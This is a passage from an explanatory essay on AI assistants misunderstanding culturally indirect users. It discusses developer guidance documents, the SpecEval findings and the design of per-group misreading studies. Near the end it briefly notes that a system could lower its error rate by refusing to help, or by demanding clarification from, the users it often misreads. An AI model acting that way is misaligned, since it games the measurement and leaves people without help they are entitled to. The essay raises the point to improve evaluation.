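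Adjusting a model to a user's nationality is unreliable because, as Atari and colleagues found, models often misjudge what people in a country value. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2024) adds that people often belong to more than one culture. For example, no single national setting fits a woman who grew up in Lagos and works in Berlin.

Each approach also has drawbacks. Presenting a range of views makes answers longer, leaves the user to choose among them, and requires someone to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. Steering risks flattery if the chatbot adopts the user's view on matters of fact, and it can easily become stereotyping if the chatbot chooses the perspective for her.

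### What developers tell their models

Developers also publish instructions about how their models should interpret people, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Although they differ in emphasis, both direct the model to look past the literal wording to what the person is trying to achieve, and allow it to ask clarifying questions.

The 2025 versions of the Model Spec come close to stating the asking rule. The model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the benefit of asking, and it should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless a mistake would be too serious. This suits requests where the user can easily correct a mistake. For the contract, it works only if the model identifies that a mistake would be serious, and the polite wording keeps the office assistant from doing so.

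Anthropic's constitution says more about what a request leaves out, including the final goals and unstated standards described earlier. It warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and it says to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But "whenever you have time" didn't seem ambiguous to the office assistant, because the phrase had one obvious meaning, which was wrong for this user.

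The constitution also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and asking which way of responding would be best overall. Anthropic mainly uses this exercise to decide how to treat requests that could be harmful, but it would help here too, because it brings to mind senders who mean something unusual. It can also reproduce the problem of pooled data. If the model imagines 100 senders of "whenever you have time" and follows the majority, it will put all 100 last, because about 82 of them can wait. The exercise helps the other 18 only if the model considers how much they stand to lose and whether asking a question would identify them.

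There is little evidence about whether models follow these documents. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write test prompts for more than 100 published rules and to judge the answers of 16 models from six developers. It found shortfalls of up to 20 percent. This tests compliance with the rules as a language model understands them, so if a model and its judge share a misreading, the judge could count it as a success. The studies of clarifying questions are more relevant, but they weren't designed to test the documents, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released before Anthropic published the current constitution in January 2026.

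Written guidance takes little effort to add and applies to every user at once, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. A model that has never learned how indirect speakers ask for urgent help won't learn it from an instruction to consider the user's deeper goals.

### Measuring who gets misread

None of these remedies has good evidence about which groups it helps, because hardly anyone measures misreading directly. Most studies score whether the answer was correct or whether people liked it. Correctness scores mix misunderstanding with other failures. Ratings are hard to compare across cultures, as *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes. In one survey it cites, Chinese and Japanese respondents tended to choose the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. If Japanese users rate a chatbot lower than Americans do, the chatbot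 may have understood them less well, or they may use the scale differently.

A better standard is the speaker's own account of what she meant. Researchers would collect real requests from people in several groups and have each person privately write down what she wanted, and by when, before seeing any answer. The system would then act on each request and separately state its interpretation. Researchers would compare these interpretations with the speakers' accounts to get an error rate for each group. Among the requests the system interpreted correctly, they could then count how often it still failed or refused to do what the speaker wanted.

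Researchers need to record her account first because a good answer can persuade people that it was what they had wanted all along. The researchers' questions can also fail in the same way as the assistant's. A polite speaker may tell a researcher that nothing is urgent, so it would be safer to ask what would happen if the work were finished the next day. Oh and colleagues recommend designing evaluations with the communities concerned, partly because outsiders don't know what they are failing to ask about. For example, Korean professional emails to a superior often begin with a remark about the season or the weather. A researcher who didn't know this might never test whether an assistant mistakes the remark for the subject of the email.

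The results should include the direction of the errors as well as their number. They should also count refusals and requests for clarification, because otherwise a system could lower its error rate by refusing to help the people it often misreads, or by asking them to clarify every request.

Such a study has to recruit minority speakers deliberately. If 5% of users are indirect speakers, a random sample of 1,000 people will include about 50 of them. With one request from each and a true error rate of 20%, the estimate for that group would typically be off by nearly 6 percentage points. Recruiting 400 indirect speakers would reduce this to 2 points. The extra recruitment costs money, and the volunteers have to reveal which group they belong to, though other users of the system don't.

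Even then, some people won't have decided exactly what they wanted when they wrote. A user who asks for "something nice for the weekend", for example, can't say which interpretation was correct. Researchers could let participants say they hadn't decided, and count it as an error if the system acted as though they had.
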